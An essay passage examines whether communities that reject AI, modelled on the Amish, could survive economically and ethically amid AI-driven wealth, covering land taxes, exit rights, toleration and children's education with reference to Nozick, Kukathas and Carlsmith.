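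The community would have to sell something to pay taxes. Many Amish now make furniture or work in factories because farmland has become too expensive for everyone to farm. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* warns that people with only unskilled labour to offer might have to work hundreds of hours to pay for a simple medical procedure. If AI made the community's skilled work cheap too, its members could sell only to customers who specifically wanted handmade goods. AI might also make medicine much cheaper, but the community would have to decide whether to let it diagnose their sick children.

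Suppose a community's neighbours became a hundred times richer. Most machine-made goods would be cheap, so the community could live at least as well as before if it was willing to buy them. But machines can't make more land where the community lives. A family there might earn $60,000 a year from a farm worth $1 million and pay $10,000 a year in property tax. If rich buyers pushed the farm's price up a hundredfold, the tax at the same rate would be $1 million a year, and the family would have to sell, even though nobody had attacked them or broken a contract.

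Nozick's theory would do little to help this family. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that he would compensate people for others' property only if it left them worse off overall than they would be in something like a world where nobody owned the land. The family would need stronger rules. Many American states already tax farmland according to what it earns as a farm, and a community could own its land jointly so that no single member could sell it. A share of the world's wealth, as in Drexler's proposal, would help the family buy land for its children, but the family would then depend on whoever paid.

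Growth elsewhere would not eventually solve the problem. If everyone's wealth doubled at the same rate, a community with a hundredth of its neighbours' wealth would be less than seven doublings behind them. But a community that refused AI would probably grow much more slowly, so the gap would keep widening.

Wealth outside would also tempt people to leave. High birth rates could offset this. If couples have six children each, a community keeps its numbers even when two-thirds of the children leave. A group of secular families with two children each would shrink as soon as anyone left, unless others joined.

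Guaranteeing the right to leave is harder than announcing it because, as Kukathas pointed out, the state has to decide the terms of exit. A 17-year-old who leaves needs somewhere to sleep, some money and an education. An AI tutor might teach her what she missed faster than a school could have taught Bontrager, so leaving could become easier than it is for the Amish now. But she would be leaving people who relied on her, and the people outside who provided her income might not need her work.

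People in such a community would lose their influence over the wider world but stay relevant in every other way, because they would need one another as farmers, teachers, nurses and friends. Outsiders might merely tolerate them. The community could offer to preserve skills in case AI systems failed, and it could show how living without AI affects people's health and happiness. Its neighbours might pay something for that, but probably not enough to give it much bargaining power. The Amish know that toleration can be withheld, because members of the religious movement they descend from were executed in sixteenth-century Europe.

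### Would frightened people accept it?

The translator would have good reason to welcome an arrangement like this, because it treats her faith as worth passing on and doesn't require her to persuade the town across the river that she is right. But she would want more than a promise of toleration, including control over the tutor, protection for the congregation's land, and more than one defender. She would also have to accept that some of her children might leave, because no arrangement with a real right of exit could guarantee that they would stay.

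Her colleague, who has no religion and fears only for her job, would get less from it. She could join a community that buys only human translations, but 10,000 people who mostly share a language need few translators, so she might have to become a farmer or a nurse. She would also give up most of what AI could offer her, perhaps including medicine. A few people would gladly make that trade, but most workers who fear for their jobs want to keep the life they have, which a right to start a different one elsewhere doesn't protect.

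The hardest person to satisfy is someone who thinks some communities' values are unjust. A woman who grew up in a sect that taught girls little besides obedience, for example, may hear a promise to leave communities alone as a promise to abandon the girls in them. One forum reader objected similarly to the quilt paper, writing that some practices are "moral atrocities full stop".

Leibo and colleagues would not tolerate every practice. They would keep widely shared condemnations of extreme acts such as war crimes. They regard these condemnations as rules that people have made and should defend because the rules protect peaceful coexistence. Their critic may want a stronger reason, since a sect could mistreat its daughters for centuries without endangering peace with anyone.

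Carlsmith gives her a better answer. A parent's authority over a home does not include a right to torture a child there, because the child has boundaries too. He would extend this protection to digital minds that can suffer, and give peaceful AI systems with unusual values some influence over the society they share with people. This settles the worst cases but leaves many others open. For example, teaching a girl that she must never lead a congregation may shape her whole life, but it is not torture. Carlsmith also admits that people could respect every boundary and still build a world without love, joy or beauty.

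The two women would have the most trouble agreeing on education. Nozick wrote that children must learn about the alternatives to their own community, but he did not say how. Natural Rights Libertarian suggests that, if intervention is needed, adults whose parents neglected their education could sue for damages, which would avoid a uniform school curriculum. But a woman who sued at 20 would not get her school years back, and parents in a poor community might be unable to pay her.

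A more promising compromise would build on what Douglas wanted. An adult from outside the community could talk privately with every child at 14, and a public fund could pay for two years of housing and schooling for anyone who left before 25. The critic would probably ask for more, such as regular visits from the age of six. The translator might accept a conversation at 14, but she might see regular visitors as being like the town's missionaries, with government backing.
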